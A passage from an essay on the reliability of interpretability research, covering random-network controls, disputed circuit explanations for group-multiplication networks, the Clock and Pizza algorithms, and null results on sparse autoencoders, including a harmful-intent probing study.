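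The behavioural test is limited too, because it also runs each circuit with replacement signals and because a circuit can give the model's answers through a different mechanism. The study shows that selecting by faithfulness can miss the circuit that behaves more like the model. It doesn't show how often this selection picks the wrong mechanism, which may happen more or less often than picking the circuit that behaves less like the model. A team can at least report agreement on new prompts next to its faithfulness score, and say when the two measures favour different circuits.

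### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, deliberately run without correcting for the number of comparisons, found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to track the photographs. With so many spots to test, some were bound to pass by chance. A wrong circuit may pass in the same way when a team tries many settings.

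*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods have the same weakness. To detect it, the paper recommends a random-network control, in which researchers run the same analysis on a network with random weights and check whether it still returns an explanation. Such a network has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned must be wrong.

The paper's first example uses BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked whether patterns in its activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several did, at the usual 5% level. These are false alarms like the salmon's, and the standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations, and it also predicted the sentiment better than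 chance. The correction won't remove this result, because the probe really can predict sentiment. The words of a review carry its sentiment, and they can remain readable after passing through random layers. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had worked out the sentiment.

To separate what a network has learned from what was already in its input, the researchers compare the trained network with many random ones. If B is the number of random networks and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

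p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Because the control needs so few random networks and they require no training, it is practical even for fairly large models.

In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, probes on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. Some findings do survive this control. Probes for parts of speech still did better on the middle layers of BERT than on random ones. Probes for the locations of places did clearly better on the late layers of Pythia-160m than on random ones, though much of the geography was already present in the vectors that represent the model's input tokens.

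A fully random network is a crude comparison for a circuit because it cannot do IOI, so a circuit found in it would only have to reproduce meaningless preferences. A team could instead randomise a single layer or use a copy of the model from early in training, as the paper suggests. Each comparison tests something different, so the team should say which one it chose and why.

### Readable features in untrained models

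The most striking result from a control of this kind concerns SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored the features automatically, by how well a language model could tell from a written explanation where each feature was active.

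The scores for trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. To check the scoring, the researchers also fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, and the scores dropped to about chance. The scoring method can therefore produce low scores, but it did not do so for a random network. A high average score alone does not show that a paper's features reflect anything the model learned.

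The explanations of the random network's features may well be correct. Many of those features respond to only one word or a handful of words, so a description such as "fires on the word 'however'" can be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, which suggests that they were becoming more abstract, while features in the random models did not change in this way. The usual score did not capture this difference. The gap in scores was wider for small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference between trained and random ones. A team therefore cannot assume that a control will give the same result on a large model as on a small one.

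### Random parts of a trained model

A team can also compare its circuit with random circuits in the same model, without changing the weights. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) did this for six circuits and also ran three stricter tests on them.

1. Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the prompts.
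2. Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model did.
3. Minimality: every edge should matter more than edges that the researchers add at random.

Two of the six circuits came from transformers with weights compiled from a program, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained models. The circuit for continuing repeated text passed two tests, the one for completing Python documentation passed one, and the IOI circuit and the circuit for predicting later years passed none. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the later-years circuit could be removed without much effect on faithfulness.

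These two circuits were nevertheless significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from arbitrary. Their strict tests are hard to pass, but a circuit can pass the first two simply because the test lacks the power to detect a fault. The team did not investigate this possibility.

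The comparison with random circuits also depends on the ablation method. When the researchers replaced signals with those from similar prompts, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead, which is another sign that the replacement signals affect the result in ways that have little to do with the circuit.

### When more data will not help

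The salmon's apparent brain activity was a statistical error that the right correction, or enough repeated scans, would remove. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a different problem as more fundamental. Several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, however much data researchers collect. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

The paper gives a minimal example in which a network has one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, that both copy it. The output Y is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who ablates B by setting it to 0 finds that A alone reproduces the output, and so publishes a circuit consisting of A. A second researcher ablates A and publishes B. Both circuits are perfectly faithful on every input. Choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between them, since they are the same size and play identical roles.

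A different experiment does distinguish the circuits. If X is 0 and the researchers force A to be 1, the real network outputs 1. The circuit that contains only B omits A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 instead refutes the circuit that contains only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both parts predicts both results correctly. Real models also contain this kind of redundancy, as the Backup Name Movers showed, but researchers do not know in advance which parts of a real model are redundant or which intervention would reveal it.

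Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps, such as AND and OR, in 535.8 consistent ways, which gave about 45,500 explanations in total. Searching the network for a proposed algorithm did not narrow the choice much. The researchers tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

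As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but they are also much larger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink at scale but argue that someone would have to show this.

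Whether it matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour can use any circuit that makes this possible. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But a researcher who claims to have found the algorithm that a model uses needs evidence against the alternatives. In the two-part example, an accurate paper would report that either A or B is enough. A paper that presents only A has a cleaner story, and reviewers can't tell from its faithfulness score that B exists.

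### Unstable methods and selective authors

None of these studies examined how researchers chose their settings. Instability comes from the methods and would exist even if nobody needed publications. If 100 teams each picked one defensible setting at random and published the result, their papers would contradict one another but would not make models look simpler than they are. That bias appears only if teams try several settings and report the most pleasing circuit, or abandon a behaviour when no setting produces one they like. Mahale's flip rate indicates how much room there is for such selection, but it is not evidence that anyone has done it.

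The IOI paper provides a small test because Miller and colleagues worked out whether several of its choices raised or lowered its score. Using averages instead of signals from single prompts raised it, and so did ablating only at particular token positions. Ablating whole heads lowered it, as did averaging before calculating the percentage. A team seeking an impressive number would probably have chosen differently on at least one of the last two, although scores above 100% would also have been awkward. The reported score of 87% looks like the product of ordinary judgement.

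Researchers could extend this test to many published circuits by re-running each one under a grid of settings and recording where the published setting ranks for faithfulness or compactness. If authors choose settings without regard to the result, those settings should rank near the middle on average. Settings that consistently rank near the top would suggest selection but not prove it, because experienced researchers may know in advance which settings suit their model. Authors who wrote down their reasons before running the analysis could show that they chose their settings this way.

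## Looking for a rival explanation: networks that learned group multiplication

A proposed circuit that holds up under every reasonable change of settings can still be wrong, because a different mechanism may produce the same results. Someone has to think of that other mechanism and test for it. In one case, three teams in succession explained how the same kind of small network combines permutations. ICML accepted the first two papers, and the third team then showed that each had left out an important part of the explanation.

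### Shuffling three objects

A permutation is a way of rearranging objects. Three objects A, B and C have six permutations, including the one that moves nothing. Doing one permutation and then another always has the same effect as one of the six. Swapping the first two places turns ABC into BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order matters.

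Mathematicians call such a collection a group. Combining any two members gives a member, one member (the identity) changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. When you combine three members in order, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair you combine first. Below, ab means doing b first and then a, and c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

The three papers concentrate on S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. The network receives one of 14,400 possible pairs of permutations, a and b, and scores each of the 120 permutations as their possible product. It has one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a rule called ReLU). That output raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. The researchers wanted to know which numbers the neurons use and why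 those numbers lead to the right answer.

### Matrices and traces

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, answered with representation theory, which studies groups by turning their members into matrices. For three objects, put the three places at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix ρ can describe, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Matrices assigned in this way form a representation, which is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. The group of permutations of three objects has this irreducible representation and two one-dimensional ones. One of those assigns 1 to every permutation. The other, called the sign, assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. *Sequential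 Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to introduce the subject.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network follows three steps.

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate answer c by tr ρ(abc⁻¹), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. In the triangle example the right answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1.

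The evidence looked strong. In the main network, the traces of two representations, the sign and a four-dimensional one called "standard", explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The researchers could recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons almost exactly. Removing the standard ρ(ab) signal raised the network's loss, a measure of its errors, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. Replacing the neurons' own signals with the exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%. The researchers found similar patterns in seven groups and two kinds of network.

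They also reported gaps in their explanation. About 12% of the variance in the "standard" neurons remained unexplained, slightly more than the 11.3% that came from ρ(ab), the product on which the algorithm depends. Removing the unexplained part did not harm performance, so they suggested it was a by-product of multiplying with ReLU neurons. Their detailed account of how the neurons multiply covered only one-dimensional representations, where each matrix is a single number. They could not say why networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, "standard-sign", which should have performed better for weights of the same overall size.

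### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on permutations of five and six objects. When they plotted the numbers that one neuron adds for different permutations, they saw only a few distinct values. Permutations with the same value formed a coset, which is the set produced by combining each member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the main one) with one fixed permutation. For example, if the subgroup is all the permutations that leave A in the first place, the coset might be all the permutations that move A to the second place.

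A simplified version of their circuit for three objects shows how this helps. Suppose b moves A from place 1 to place m, and a moves whatever is in place n to place 3. Then ab puts A in place 3 exactly when m = n. A neuron can check this by adding −2, 0 or 2 when m is 1, 2 or 3, and 2, 0 or −2 when n is 1, 2 or 3. The sum is zero when m and n match. When they differ, it may be negative, which ReLU turns into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed fires in those cases. If either neuron fires, A is not in place 3, and the network raises the score of every answer that puts A somewhere else. With nine such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, only the right answer receives every increase.

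Stander and colleagues measured how well a neuron fits this description by adding up the variance within each coset and dividing by the neuron's total variance. Over 99.2% of neurons in 228 networks scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below one millionth. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm fits cosets equally well. In the triangle example, the trace of a permutation's 2×2 matrix is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one, which gives 3 − 1 = 2 for the identity, 1 − 1 = 0 for a swap and 0 − 1 = −1 for a rotation. So tr ρ(abc⁻¹) is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. A network that only counts matching places will therefore produce scores that follow the traces, without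 multiplying any matrices. Apart from the one-dimensional sign, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication in their networks.

### Tests that any network could pass

Stander and colleagues also intervened on the networks in ways designed to confirm the coset circuit. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where 50 + 10 gives 7. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, so the networks cannot be using the coset circuit. The table shows the average accuracy of each kind of network.

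| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the lookup tables for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

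Every result went in the same direction for both. Stander and colleagues had considered the absolute-value test especially telling because it lowered the loss, which the matrix algorithm gave no reason to expect. The test also lowered the loss in the modulo-53 networks. The interventions could have exposed a mistake in the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence that the account was right.

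### What both teams had missed

Wu and colleagues found a pattern that links the two accounts. In the triangle example, every matrix moves corners onto corners. They call a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange a ρ-set. In the networks they could explain, there is at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors u and u′ in a ρ-set U, and all these neurons share one fixed direction v. Together they give each candidate answer c the score

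F(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(c)u′ · ReLU[uᵀρ(a)v − vᵀρ(b)u′],

where the sum runs over all the pairs. Because the matrices only rearrange the vectors, relabelling them turns this into

F(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)u′ · ReLU[vᵀ(u − u′)].

When c = ab, the matrix in the second formula is the identity. For a triangle whose corners are at distance 1 from the centre, uᵀu′ is then 1 if u and u′ are the same corner and −½ if they are different. Pairs with the same corner contribute nothing because their ReLU term is zero, and the minus sign in front makes the contributions of the other pairs positive. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some corners onto others, so some of these other pairs have the value 1 instead of −½, which lowers the score.

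The formula explains both earlier observations. Each neuron's input, such as uᵀρ(a)v, is a combination of the entries of one representation's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. It is also the same for every permutation in a coset, as Stander and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this form. Both earlier teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how they combine.

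The new account also explained the puzzle of the standard representation. The smallest ρ-set for that representation has 5 vectors, so a full circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The smallest ρ-set for standard-sign has 10 vectors, so a full circuit needs 100. The account explained the absolute-value result too. ReLU(s) equals (s + |s|)/2, and the s/2 parts cancel across the circuit, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles the neurons' useful signal.

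### Explanations that guarantee accuracy

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by how much accuracy each could guarantee. They built an idealised network that followed an explanation exactly, and calculated the margin between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong answer. They also calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin was larger than this limit, the real network had to be right. Trying all 14,400 pairs would give the true accuracy, so a useful explanation should also make the calculation faster.

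The team trained 100 networks on S₅. Checking every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds per network and showed that all of them were 100% accurate. A check based on the ρ-set explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 50.4%, while one based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0%. They also could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix algorithm, because it does not specify what the neurons calculate.

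The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the ρ-set account, because the direction v varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. Yet all 100 had the properties that the two earlier papers described. Checking for those properties would have made every network look explained, including the ones that the team did not understand.

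A guarantee of zero does not prove that an explanation is false, and it is much less informative than a high guarantee. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal account of cosets into a calculation, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved part of this account in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They showed that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, with weights of the simple form that Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof covers networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU.

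### A correct prediction for the wrong reason

The matrix algorithm was the prediction Nanda had felt so sure of before the key evidence came in. Sam Marks suggested the core idea, and Nanda developed the complete version. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda uses the episode to warn that even complex predictions can come true for the wrong reasons.

A successful prediction is impressive because its author can't have fitted the story to the result. But a rival explanation may predict the same result. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

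odds after the result = odds before × P(result | matrices) / P(result | cosets).

If both accounts imply that the scores will follow the traces, the fraction is about 1 and the odds barely change. The result was still useful because it counted against other possibilities, such as a network that had memorised the answers. Preregistration would not have solved the problem, because the result would have passed a preregistered requirement that the traces explain at least 80% of the variance.

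### The Clock and the Pizza

Something similar had happened with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Nanda and other researchers had described in detail how a small transformer does this by placing the numbers around circles and adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock and found that very similar networks use another, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two numbers' positions on the circle and finds the answer from the slice in which the average lies.

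Here a, b and c are numbers, p is the modulus, and w is 2πk/p for some whole number k. For each circle, the methods score a candidate answer c as follows:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both methods use circles and usually give the right answer the highest score, so neither fact can tell them apart. When c is the right answer, a + b, the cosine that appears in both scores equals 1. The Clock's score is then the same for every pair of numbers, while the Pizza's depends on a − b and falls to zero when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence in two networks, and also tested whether small changes to either input affect the score in the same way.

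| Measurement | Clock | Pizza | Network with normal attention | Network with fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of the right answer's score from a − b (0 to 1) | Usually 0.4 to 1 | Usually 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the response to each input (−1 to 1) | Lower | Near 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

The network with fixed attention, which gives every position the same weight, matched the Pizza formula. When the researchers kept only one of its circles at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% could have seemed like a reasonable fit to a noisy network.

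Zhong and colleagues also reported how often neither method applied. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for future work.

Later researchers questioned the distinction. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines the networks that Zhong and colleagues published, and reports that the Clock network has the same disc-shaped pattern and dependence on a − b as the Pizza network. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one procedure, in which each neuron narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the network combines this information. Whether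 two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is, because a more abstract description covers more networks but gives less information about each one.

### How to test a rival

These cases suggest a procedure for any team that thinks it has found a mechanism.

1. Write down the best rival that fits the results so far, in enough detail to make numerical predictions. A colleague who doubts the favoured explanation may be better at this than its author.
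2. Find an intervention or measurement for which the two explanations predict different results. Zhong and colleagues noticed that one network's scores depended on a − b, worked out a formula that explained this, and then used the dependence to tell the two methods apart.
3. Run the test on the network, and also on a control network where the favoured explanation cannot be true, as Wu and colleagues did with addition modulo 53. If both give the same result, the test does not support the explanation.
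4. Report what neither explanation covers, including the unexplained variance within each network and the number of networks that fit neither account.

Comparing the scores with the traces would fail at the second step for the matrix and coset explanations. Plotting each neuron's values is more useful, because the coset account allows only a few distinct values and the matrix algorithm allows many other patterns.

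A team can test only the rival explanations it thinks of, and ruling one out may leave others, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. Wu and colleagues partly avoided this problem. They could not guarantee some networks' accuracy, which showed that their explanation was incomplete even though they had no rival to it. But they were studying a one-layer network and had a complete list of its inputs, which nobody has for a language model.

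### An ordinary correction?

Many scientists would say the system worked. The coset paper appeared ten months after the matrix paper, and the ρ-set paper ten months after that. Chughtai and colleagues had released their code and reported the unexplained 12%. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". ICML published their criticism as well as the original. Nothing suggests that anyone hid a result. The original paper's finding of "mixed evidence" on whether networks learn the same solutions was also not especially tidy.

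This view is largely persuasive, and the episode is weak evidence that publication incentives caused the mistake. It does show that reviewers can accept claims of completeness too easily. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" the circuits that networks learn for this task, and Stander and colleagues wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered their networks. Reviewers accepted both papers, although neither explained how all the neurons work together. Incentives may have encouraged the wording, but researchers who believed they had finished would have written the same thing.

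The conditions for a correction were also unusually good, because the researchers knew the exact rules of the task, could test every input and could inspect every neuron. Even so, Stander and colleagues say it took "extensive effort" to understand why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones. Circuits in language models are much harder to check. Lan and colleagues cite the dispute as a reason to audit interpretability studies. The dispute arose only because another team chose to study the same network again, and we can't tell from this one case how many other published explanations would change if someone re-examined them.

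## Publishing a null result

The teams that studied group multiplication could correct one another because each had an explanation to publish. A team that looks for a mechanism and finds none has less to show, and at first it can't be sure why it found nothing. Its method may not work, the behaviour may have no compact circuit, the experiment may have been too weak to tell, or the code may be wrong.

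### Telling the failures apart

Nanda gives less weight to failures when there is no evidence that the researchers were competent. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a behaviour has a small circuit. If the circuit exists, a careful team would find it 90% of the time and a careless team 30% of the time, and neither would report a circuit that isn't there. A null result lowers the chance that the circuit exists to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 9%, if it comes from the careful team, but only to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.5), or 41%, if it comes from the careless one. Readers of a null result therefore need to know how likely the team was to succeed if there was something to find.

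A positive control helps readers judge a null result. The team runs the same search on a mechanism it already knows, such as one in a transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program, or a well-studied circuit in the same model. If the search misses that too, its failure on the new behaviour means very little. The table lists this and other checks in a sensible order.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
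|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | Patch nothing, then everything; search for a known circuit | Patching nothing changes the output, patching everything fails to reproduce the other run, or the team's program misses a circuit that a published program finds |
| Weak experiment | Repeat with new seeds and more prompts; plant an artificial effect of known size | The scores vary by more than the expected effect, or the test misses the planted one |
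| Unsuitable method | Try another method on the same data; try the original on data with a known answer | The other method succeeds, or the original fails even though its code is right |
| No compact circuit | Add components in order of importance, using several methods | Faithfulness rises slowly with every method, and every method passes its control |

A control can be too easy, because a search that recovers a circuit of five heads may still miss one of fifty. A team should therefore try controls of several sizes and report the largest circuit the search recovers. Even then, a finding of "no compact circuit" applies only to the units the team searched, since a behaviour spread over hundreds of heads might involve only a few SAE features.

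Weak experiments are a real problem in research on SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran standard benchmarks five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs have to differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. For a benchmark that uses 113 datasets, this was 0.008 on an average score of 0.800. Another benchmark removes the features linked to one class and checks that only that class becomes harder to detect. One version of it needed a difference of 0.083 on an average score of 0.094. An SAE could nearly double that score by luck, and a real improvement could easily look like a null result.

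Chanin also made artificial data from known features and built a perfect SAE by giving it those features. This is a positive control for the benchmark, because if a perfect SAE does badly on a test, the test must be bad.

Lee sorts failures into flawed methods, sound experiments with a negative outcome, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two occurred. Most abandoned searches for a circuit probably belong in the last group, because few people thoroughly check the methods of a project they are about to drop.

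### Google DeepMind's test of SAEs

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted what is probably the field's best-known null result. They had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler tools could not. They chose a task that matters outside interpretability, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. Some prompts included a jailbreak, wording designed to get past a model's safety training.

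The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. The SAE probe used only one feature or a few. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones, because using only a few meaningful concepts would give it less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

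The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request to copy out an alarming text in capitals. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one.

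| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss if the probe reads the original SAE's reconstruction instead | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Same loss after further training of the SAE on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap. The last two rows of the table show that the SAEs also lost some relevant information, which mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

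The linear probe was a positive control. Its near-perfect score showed that the activations contained the information and that the test could detect it, so the null result was not due to a weak experiment. A bug in the SAE code was still possible, but the team got similar results after training its SAEs in several ways and selecting features in two ways.

That left several explanations, and Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or they may have had features for both misleading patterns and the real signal, in which case training the probe would not have favoured the real signal.

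The SAEs did help in one way. A feature that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, a clue that any probe could have exploited. The team removed such clues before the final comparison. Removing them helped the linear probe too, so the results understate what the SAEs contributed.

### What the result meant

The team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs but kept using them as a tool. The probing result alone would not have led to this decision. Smith and colleagues also cited other groups' failures in probing, steering, and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and noted that the few clear successes were mostly in niche settings. They published the work as informal "snippets" because they thought it might help other researchers but didn't think it suited a paper.

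Readers on LessWrong received the post well, and a moderator featured it partly because it reported negative results. However, these readers already had reason to trust the team's competence. An unknown student with the same graphs might have had more trouble persuading anyone that SAEs were at fault.

Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten linear probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features' descriptions and exclude misleading features. Nanda, a member of the team, replied that they want to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can detect it and SAEs can't.

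The experiment seems to be good evidence against using SAEs for this job, but much weaker evidence that they fail to find the concepts a model uses. Afterwards, the team said it was "a lot more confused" about whether an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. It had made a clear prediction without first working out what it would mean if the prediction failed.

In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already have a concept in mind. He also said he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve its SAEs' reconstruction scores. He learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, even though many of the results were negative.

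### The same question on 113 datasets

A single task may happen to suit one tool, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets, with questions ranging from whether a sentence is grammatical to whether a headline appeared on the front page. They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on the test data. They then added SAE probes to the options. If SAEs were useful, the practitioner's average test score should have risen.

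With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAEs also didn't help when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. The team compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, and the SAE probes did worse on average.

The team also investigated the cause of the failure. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. For this dataset, the failure therefore came from what the SAE had learned, not from a lack of data.

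The team nearly reached a more positive conclusion. SAE probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, this rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. But the baselines were still reading only the last token. When the baselines could use the whole prompt too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

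Kantamneni and Engels (2025) write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a better baseline. This discouraged them because they wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. A less patient team could have stopped at 19.6% and published the result as a success.

One reader objected that the team had tested every dataset at the same layer, chosen because the baselines did best there. Someone replied, conceding that this favoured the baselines somewhat but doubting that it made much difference.

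ICML published Kantamneni and colleagues' paper in 2025, so a null result can pass review at a main conference. The paper contradicted a popular belief and explained some of the failures, both qualities that NeurIPS now asks for. It also supports DeepMind's result, although the two are not fully independent because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

SAEs had been one of the field's most popular subjects for more than a year, yet Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier negative results on practical tasks. Publication bias may explain this, if other teams got negative results and did not publish them. It is also possible that few teams had tested SAEs on such tasks.

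### A partial recovery for steering

Researchers can also get a null result by using a good tool badly. Steering means changing a model's activations as it runs, so that its output moves towards a chosen concept. AxBench, a steering benchmark, had found that SAE features were poor at this. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) suspected that people were picking the wrong features.

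Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the text that activates it. But a feature that detects a word doesn't necessarily make the model produce that word. Arad and colleagues therefore gave each feature an output score by turning it up strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measuring how much more likely its associated words became. Features that were good at detecting words were rarely good at producing them. The table compares several ways of steering Gemma 2 9B on AxBench, where higher scores are better.

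| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues repeated the test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The selected features scored about three times as high as AxBench had reported. But much of the improvement appeared when Arad and colleagues repeated the test without selecting features. They suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the language model that graded the results is unstable. Compared with this repeat, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The averages for the selected features also leave out concepts whose features had low output scores, while the other methods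 were tested on every concept.

The original result was too pessimistic about SAEs, and part of the failure came from how people chose features. The practical conclusion still holds, because a simple request in the prompt scored about twice as high as the best SAE result.

### Results from 2026

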